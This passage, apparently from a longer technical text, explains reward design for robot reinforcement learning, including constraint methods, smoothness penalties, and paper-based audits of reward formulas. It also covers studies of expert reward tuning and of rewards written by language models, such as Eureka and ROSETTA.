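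If breaking a limit of this kind gains the robot more reward than the cut takes away, the best policy still breaks it. For example, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach targets up to 2.5 metres away within 10 seconds, and set a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second. At that speed, the robot needs the full 10 seconds to cover 2.5 metres, with no time to speed up or slow down. It exceeded the limit 11.6% of the time, about half as often as a policy trained without this kind of limit (22.7%).

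The limits worked much better where there was no such conflict. The robot exceeded its knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.9% without the limits. For events that must never happen, such as a fall, the designer can set p_max to 100%, so that one violation removes all later reward. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues recorded no violations of these stricter limits in 5,000 test episodes.

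### Different limits for arms and legs

A walking humanoid needs quick legs to keep its balance but can usually keep its arms still. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) therefore let the legs and waist of a Unitree G1 accelerate at up to 600 radians per second squared, but limited the arms to 20. The arms also had tighter limits on torque, speed and changes in the command.

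The method is a version of constraints as terminations in which the cut begins before the robot reaches the limit. Between 70% and 100% of a limit, the cut is

δ = p_max × (1 − (1 − u)²)

where u rises from 0 to 1 over that range. For the arms p_max is 50%, so at 85% of the limit, where u = 0.5, the cut is already 37.5% per step. The robot thus has a strong reason to stay below 70%, and the practical limit on its arms is closer to 14 radians per second squared than to 20. When Panchal and colleagues moved the start of the cut down to 50%, training collapsed.

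The table gives simulation results. The first two columns show how fast the commands changed, in radians per second, and the last shows the reward for following the commanded speed.

| Policy | Arms | Legs and waist | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty on action rate | 4.57 | 11.99 | 39.0 |
| Penalty on action rate and second difference | 1.72 | 5.92 | 36.0 |
| Same limits for the whole body | 1.63 | 6.70 | 34.2 |
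| Separate limits, cut starts at the limit | 0.83 | 5.99 | not reported |
| Separate limits, cut starts at 70% | 0.65 | 5.02 | 35.0 |

Most of the improvement in the arms came from the separate limits, before the earlier cut was added. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the other methods. The policy in the third row had the legs' loose limits on its arms as well, so nothing pushed it to keep them still. The two penalties also weighted every joint equally, though a designer could easily give the arms a larger weight. The experiment is good evidence for treating arms and legs differently, but it doesn't show whether limits do this better than weights.

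The policy trained with the second penalty also rarely exceeded the limits, doing so in no more than 0.31% of steps, compared with 0.16% or less for the full method. A well-tuned penalty can evidently keep a robot mostly within limits that its reward doesn't include.

On the real G1, the full method cut the rate of change in the arm commands from 0.25 to 0.10 radians per second compared with the second penalty, while the rate for the legs hardly changed (1.04 against 1.03). The wrist shook 18% to 33% less on five kinds of ground, including grass and gravel. With a 1.2 kg weight in its hand, which wasn't part of training, the robot completed every run unaided using the full method, but an operator had to step in with the comparison policies. These figures come from three runs each.

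Panchal and colleagues chose the limits by measuring how an existing policy moved. They set the limits near the normal range for the legs and towards the bottom of the normal range for the arms. This is easier than guessing weights, but it requires a policy that already walks.

### Smoothing outside the reward

The designer can also leave the reward alone and smooth the commands. The simplest tool is a filter between the policy and the motors:

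output = α × new command + (1 − α) × previous output

With α = 0.2, a command that flips between +1 and −1 at every step produces an output that swings only about 0.11 either way. The policy cannot bypass this smoothing. But the filter also slows down commands that should be fast. If the robot slips and its command jumps from 0 to 1, the output takes 11 steps to pass 0.9, or 0.22 seconds at 50 commands per second. Xie and colleagues note that filters weaken a robot's response to being pushed and can spoil fast movements.

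Other methods train the policy to react less strongly to small changes in its input, such as sensor noise. If a joint reading wobbles by 0.01 radians and the policy multiplies the wobble by 20, the command shakes by 0.2. The Jacobian J is the table of all these multipliers, with one row for each command and one column for each number in the state:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂aᵢ/∂sⱼ

CAPS, which Mysore and colleagues published in 2021, estimates this sensitivity by sampling states close to those the robot visited and comparing the policy's commands there. An accurate estimate takes many samples. Lipschitz-constrained policies (Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead penalise how quickly the likelihood of an action changes with the state, which tests one random direction at a time. Xie and colleagues penalise the whole table directly:

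training loss = usual loss + 10 × ‖J‖²

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Since this term is part of the training loss and not the reward, it doesn't add up over an episode, and the robot can't reduce it by falling over early. The learner also knows directly how to change the network to lower it. With a penalty in the reward, by contrast, the robot has to stumble on smoother movements by chance before it can learn from them.

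The drawback is computing time. With an ordinary network, each round of training took about 1.5 times as long and the policy needed almost twice as many rounds, so training took nearly three times as long overall. To avoid this, Xie and colleagues designed a simpler network. At each moment of the reference motion, it outputs a matrix K and a vector k, and the command is

a = Ks + k + â

where s is the robot's state and â is the joint angle in the reference. The Jacobian is then simply K, which the network has already computed.

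The table gives the percentage of the command signal's energy above 10 Hz for a simulated humanoid, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Action-rate penalty, weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Lipschitz | 9.5 | 33.5 | 21.0 |
| Jacobian, ordinary network | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian, simpler network | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

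With the simpler network, the policy learned fastest on all three movements and was the smoothest of these policies on two. It did worse on the backflip. A low Jacobian stops small changes in the state from causing large changes in the command, but the state itself changes quickly in a flip, so the commands can still change quickly too. An action-rate penalty with the right weight gave smoother commands for the backflip. The main advantage of the Jacobian penalty is that one weight, 10, worked for every movement.

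The poor Lipschitz results call for some caution. The paper defines the Lipschitz penalty as ‖Jᵀε‖², where ε is the random noise added to the commands in training. The noise has a variance of 0.01, so the penalty averages 0.01 × ‖J‖². Xie and colleagues gave both penalties a weight of 10, which would make the Lipschitz penalty about 100 times weaker. If their code matches the formula, its small effect is unsurprising.

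Panchal and colleagues got better results with a Lipschitz method on the simulated G1. Commands to the robot's arms changed at 1.76 radians per second, compared with 4.57 for the plain action-rate penalty, but the task reward fell from 39.0 to 30.7.

All the results for the Jacobian penalty come from robots that copied a reference motion. The reference supplies most of the movement through k and â, and the policy only makes corrections, so low sensitivity to the state reduces its performance little. An arm rewarded only when a cup is on a shelf has no reference. It has to use the cup's position to decide where to move, so its commands must depend on the state, and the same penalty could interfere with the task.

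### What the designer still has to choose

Each method replaces the choice of a weight with another choice.

| Method | What the designer chooses | When standing still can win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | The weight of each term | While success is rare, or if the weight is too large for an expert |
| Two stages | The final weight, which terms count as the task, when to switch | In the second stage, if the final weight is too large |
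| Lagrangian method | The limit and the step size for the price | If the price rises before the robot learns the task |
| Constraints as terminations | The limits and the largest cut | If the reward also favours smoothness or low effort; never if only success counts, though it may earn almost nothing |
| Filter | The strength of the filter | No effect on the reward |
| Jacobian or Lipschitz penalty | The weight and perhaps the type of network | No effect on the reward, but too large a weight makes the policy ignore its sensors |

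Whether to use a weight or a limit depends on what the designer wants to protect. A limit makes sense for motor torque, because reducing it from half the motor's rated torque to a third does the motor little good. A weight makes sense for battery charge, since every joule saved is useful. Kordos and colleagues combined a limit and a weight in this way.

For the arm with the cup, the easiest first step is to measure how often it succeeds before adding any penalty. At a 60% success rate, the penalty in a 100-step task can be up to about 0.0035 per step, and a plain weighted sum may be enough. At 2%, the limit is about 0.0001, and it is better to train the arm on the cup reward alone until it succeeds regularly, then add the penalty. If the arm starts leaving the cup on the table as the penalty grows, the final weight is too large, and increasing it more slowly won't help.

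## Testing a reward before and after training

A designer can use arithmetic alone to test a reward formula before training a robot on it. The designer describes a few possible attempts at the task, calculates the return of each, and checks whether better attempts get higher returns.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks like these and applied them to rewards from 19 papers on self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly with help from the researchers who wrote them.

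### A crash or a parked car

It is hard to say how many points a drive deserves, but often easy to say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, ignoring discounting, and in seven cases the crash had the higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less.)

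Another of the seven was for driving through a roundabout. Every tenth of a second, the car earns points equal to its speed in metres per second, with fewer for going faster than 5, and loses 0.1 points. It loses 10 points for a collision and 1 for leaving its lane.

| Drive | Calculation | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrives after 25 seconds | 250 × (5 − 0.1) | 1,225 |
| Crashes halfway | 125 × (5 − 0.1) − 10 − 1 | 601.5 |
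| Stays parked for 50 seconds | 500 × (−0.1) | −50 |

The car gains enough reward in about a fifth of a second of driving to offset the collision penalty of 10, even though the penalty looks large next to the 0.1.

### How likely a crash can be

The other two rewards rank the parked car above the crash. But a car on the road doesn't choose between parking and a certain crash. It chooses between parking and a drive that will probably go well. The next check therefore finds the probability of success, p, at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

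G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

One of these two rewards was for crossing a junction. The car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and gains 1 for getting across. Crossing in 4 seconds gives a return of 0.8, crashing halfway gives −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit gives −1. The equation gives p = 0.835, so driving has a higher expected return than waiting even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. Since the crossing is about 20 metres long, that is one collision every 110 metres.

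The other reward was the strictest of the nine, and its break-even point was one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than that. (They print a return of −515.71 for the crash, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The full formula gives about −2,342, which fits their figure of one kilometre.)

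Suppose the designer of the junction reward wanted the car to drive only if it crashed less than once in a million crossings. The collision penalty would have to be about 1.8 million instead of 10. A car that was still learning would then do best by never moving. Large smoothness penalties cause the same problem. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

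### Terms that reward a means

Knox and colleagues also found that 13 of the 19 papers used terms that reward a way of driving instead of its result. The terms rewarded cars for overtaking, or penalised them for straying from the middle of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. Each term is usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

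Outcome terms can conflict too. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. But a correctly weighted fuel penalty is tiny compared with the harm of a collision, so the car still accelerates. By contrast, a car that gives up safety to stay in the middle of its lane does so for something that benefits nobody.

Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated these terms from the task reward or discussed whether they changed the best policy. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the two parts separately and reporting the return for each.

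Removing such terms doesn't help if the outcome is badly measured. Suppose taxis are rewarded for the share of each route they cover. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway earns as much as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would prefer the second taxi. A robot arm rewarded for the share of the distance it carries a cup could leave every cup halfway to the shelf and score as well as an arm that shelves half the cups and doesn't move the rest.

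Another check is whether the researchers fully described the task. Only one of the ten papers gave the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending an episode. Such details can affect whether a robot learns at all. Lewis and colleagues found that their simulated arm learned far more easily when its targets came from a small region than when they could be anywhere within reach. Published descriptions of such tasks often omit this restriction on the targets.

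### Auditing a table-wiping arm

Here is how the checks might work for an arm that wipes a table. The table has 100 square tiles, 20 of which are dirty at the start, and each stroke of the cloth wipes one tile. The designer is considering three rewards:

- 1 point per wiping stroke
- 1 point per dirty tile wiped clean
- 1 point per clean tile at the end, minus 0.1 per stroke for effort.

The table shows the undiscounted returns for four invented attempts. In the third, the arm cleans the tabletop, knocks over a cup of coffee that dirties 15 tiles, and wipes those too.

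| Attempt | Strokes made | Dirt removed | Clean area minus effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wipes well | 20 | 20 | 100 − 2 = 98 |
| Wipes a clean spot | 40 | 0 | 80 − 4 = 76 |
| Spills and wipes again | 35 | 35 | 100 − 3.5 = 96.5 |
| Stays still | 0 | 0 | 80 − 0 = 80 |

Most people would agree that wiping well is the best attempt, and that staying still is better than wearing out the cloth on a clean spot. They might disagree about whether spilling coffee and cleaning it up is better than staying still, so this pair isn't useful for testing a reward.

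The reward for strokes ranks both pairs incorrectly. It gives the highest score to the arm that rubs a clean spot and the lowest to the arm that stays still. The reward for dirt removed gives the highest score to the arm that makes a spill, for the same reason that it rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for dumping its dirt. It also gives the same score to staying still and rubbing a clean spot. The third reward ranks both pairs correctly.

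But the third reward scores the spill only 1.5 points below wiping well, and that gap comes entirely from the 15 extra strokes in the second clean-up. The reward doesn't count the wasted coffee, so the two attempts would tie if the designer dropped the effort term.

A fifth attempt exposes a worse gap. If the arm wipes well but knocks a glass onto the floor, it still gets 98, because the reward covers only the table. The designer could subtract 50 points for a broken glass. But staying put earns 80 and wiping without breakage earns 98, so wiping still earns more on average as long as the chance of breaking a glass is below 18/50, or 36%. To lower that threshold to one in a thousand, the penalty has to be 18,000.

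### Finding the attempts that matter

An audit like this depends on the designer thinking of the right attempts, but after training the designer can also use attempts the robot has made. Knox and colleagues suggest taking an attempt with some unwanted behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the trained arm wipes every tile twice, for example, the designer can score the same attempt with one pass per tile. Under the third reward, the single pass scores higher, so the arm needs more training rather than a new reward. Under the reward for strokes, the double pass scores higher, so the formula needs fixing.

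Nobody can work out a reward model's score on paper, so the designer has to run the model on recorded attempts, as Luo and colleagues did for the drawer task. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's. It warns that this measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

A reward can also work in one place and fail in another. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that searches for surroundings likely to expose a flaw, so that the designer can correct the reward. The most useful surroundings didn't always look difficult. In one example, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. The search led to good rewards faster than choosing roads at random or by difficulty, but the tests used a simulated designer.

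*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes making the robot uncertain about its reward. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, it considers other rewards that fit the same evidence and acts cautiously.

### What happens when experts tune rewards

Most designers write a reward, train a robot, watch what it does and then adjust the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward this way.

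Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It can't eat while thirsty. The aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

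They first trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by people, and tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across the six pairs of algorithms. How well a reward worked in one set-up was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work in another.

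The scores covered all of training, so they reflect how fast an agent learned as well as how good it became. Two rewards could lead to equally good final policies and still rank far apart.

In the second part, 30 people each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Most were PhD students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of their final rewards had a best policy that was also best for the real task. Only 47% met this standard in every layout.

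One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1.0 |

They look reasonable, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step without ever eating. The alternative is to walk to the food, eat for about ten steps until thirsty, and walk back. If the walk takes 3 steps, a round trip earns roughly

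(3 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 3 × 0.05) / 16 ≈ 0.71 per step

which is better than staying. If the walk takes 9 steps, the same sum gives about 0.50. The agent will also usually get thirsty before it arrives and have to turn back, so staying at the water is better.

Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to the way people think about rewards. Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Adding up the rewards for a whole attempt, as in the table-wiping audit, would have exposed the problem.

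They also report that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 they could assess) tuned their reward too closely to their own set-up. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm, then submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The 68% is probably too high, because it includes anyone who had tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Some of them may have just chosen badly, even if their final reward wasn't especially suited to their own algorithm.

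None of this involved a robot. A reward for a real arm has many more than four numbers, so its designers can go wrong in more ways, but they also have more reason to check their work than people doing a one-hour exercise. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that helps the chosen algorithm learn it. The designer can then tune the learning reward freely and judge the results by the task reward.

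### When a better learner does worse

A reward that seems fine with a weak learner can fail with a stronger one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports an early systematic test of this, using nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments. The researchers trained agents on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly as the agents' networks grew. For example, rewarding a high average speed in traffic can lead cars to block a motorway slip road, which keeps the motorway clear but strands the cars waiting to join it.

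The faults were of three kinds, all of which could affect the table-wiping arm:

- The reward includes the right things with the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for a broken glass.
- It uses the wrong measure of the right thing, such as dirt removed instead of clean area.
- It covers too little, such as only the half of the table that the camera can see.

The drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues don't test this claim on robot arms, because they varied the reward and not the learner's ability.

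The risk from stronger learners also applies when designers tune a reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer after settling on a reward than they did while tuning it. The extra training could produce a policy that exploits a loophole the designer never saw during tuning. The checks are worth repeating after a longer training run or a switch to a larger network.

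### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write the reward formula as a computer program. *Eureka* (2023) automated the usual cycle of trial and error:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward programs.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy with each one.
3. A separate measure of success, supplied in advance, scores the policies.
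4. The language model receives the best reward program with feedback on its results, and writes new ones.

The search selects the program that scores best on the separate measure, so someone still has to define success correctly. If that measure counted strokes, the search would favour whichever program produced the most strokes. The programs can also end up suited to one algorithm, as rewards designed by people can, because the search tests them with only that algorithm.

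Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Reward*, also used language models to turn a written goal into a reward with guidance for intermediate steps.

A language model's first attempt at a reward can look sensible and still be wrong. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward for a simulated walker that a language model wrote without any feedback from training. The reward used the right three quantities: forward speed, upright posture and torso height. But it penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second, although walking that fast wasn't a mistake in this task, and it rewarded the walker for not walking. Comparing the returns for standing still and walking would have exposed the second problem before training.

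### Asking whether people are satisfied

*ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people change a robot's task in ordinary language. A person watches a video of a simulated arm and says what it should do differently, such as "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." One language model interprets the request in the context of the scene and plans the stages of the task. A second model writes the reward program used to train the arm.

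The resulting rewards mix outcomes and motions. A request to move a ball one target's width to the right changed the ball's goal position, while the request to slow down added a penalty of 0.5 whenever a measured speed exceeded 0.02. The instructions to the language model require each stage to be a change in the state of the environment, not a particular action. But they count the robot as part of the environment, and some of their examples reward it for reaching a position or moving more smoothly. If a person asks for slower movement because the robot is stressful to watch, slowness is part of what they want, not just a means to something else.

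Srivastava and colleagues measured three things for each of 116 requests:

| Measure | How they obtained it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | The success test in the generated program | 87% |
| Match between request and program | Roboticists read the program and rated it | 78% |
| Satisfaction | The person who made the request watched the result and answered a survey | More satisfied for 86% of requests |

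The language model writes the success test, so a robot can pass it without doing what the person asked. This happened when the system largely ignored an oddly worded request and made only small changes to the previous reward, so the arm succeeded at nearly the same task as before.

The opposite also happened. One person asked the arm to push a ball next to a bin instead of picking it up. Some of the trained policies picked up the ball and placed it correctly, which passed the success test. The person preferred a policy that pushed the ball gently but never got it to the right place. This person cared more about how the arm moved than where the ball ended up, though the request didn't make that clear.

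People chose their favourite from several trained policies, and only 66% of their choices had the highest success rate available. The 87% in the table is an average over the most successful policy for each request, so it often describes a policy the person didn't choose. The satisfaction figure may also make the system look better than it is, because people were comparing a favourite they had picked themselves with the previous version.

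Srivastava and colleagues report 33% higher satisfaction with their method than with those from *Eureka* and *Text2Reward*. They gave every method only one round per request, although the other two were designed to improve a reward over several rounds. This fairly tests how quickly a method adapts to a new request, but not which method writes the best reward for a fixed task. When people only wanted to correct the existing task, the three methods did about equally well.

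Some requests were impossible to satisfy because the reward had almost no memory. For example, if a person asked the gripper to pause 2 cm above a ball and then continue, the best policies paused and never moved on. Srivastava and colleagues therefore told people to avoid such requests.

They also tried some of the policies on a real arm that rearranged three cubes. Over four pairs of requests, the arm succeeded 72.5% of the time after the first request and 80% after the second.

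One of their failures shows why watching a trained robot isn't enough. A generated program had set the target for picking up an apple 10 cm too high, but the arm learned the task anyway, partly by luck. When the person made another request, the language model copied the error into the next program. This time the arm kept reaching for the apple without lowering its gripper far enough. A simple check of the first program would have caught the mistake, because an arm that stopped 10 cm above the apple would have scored higher for its position than one that reached it.
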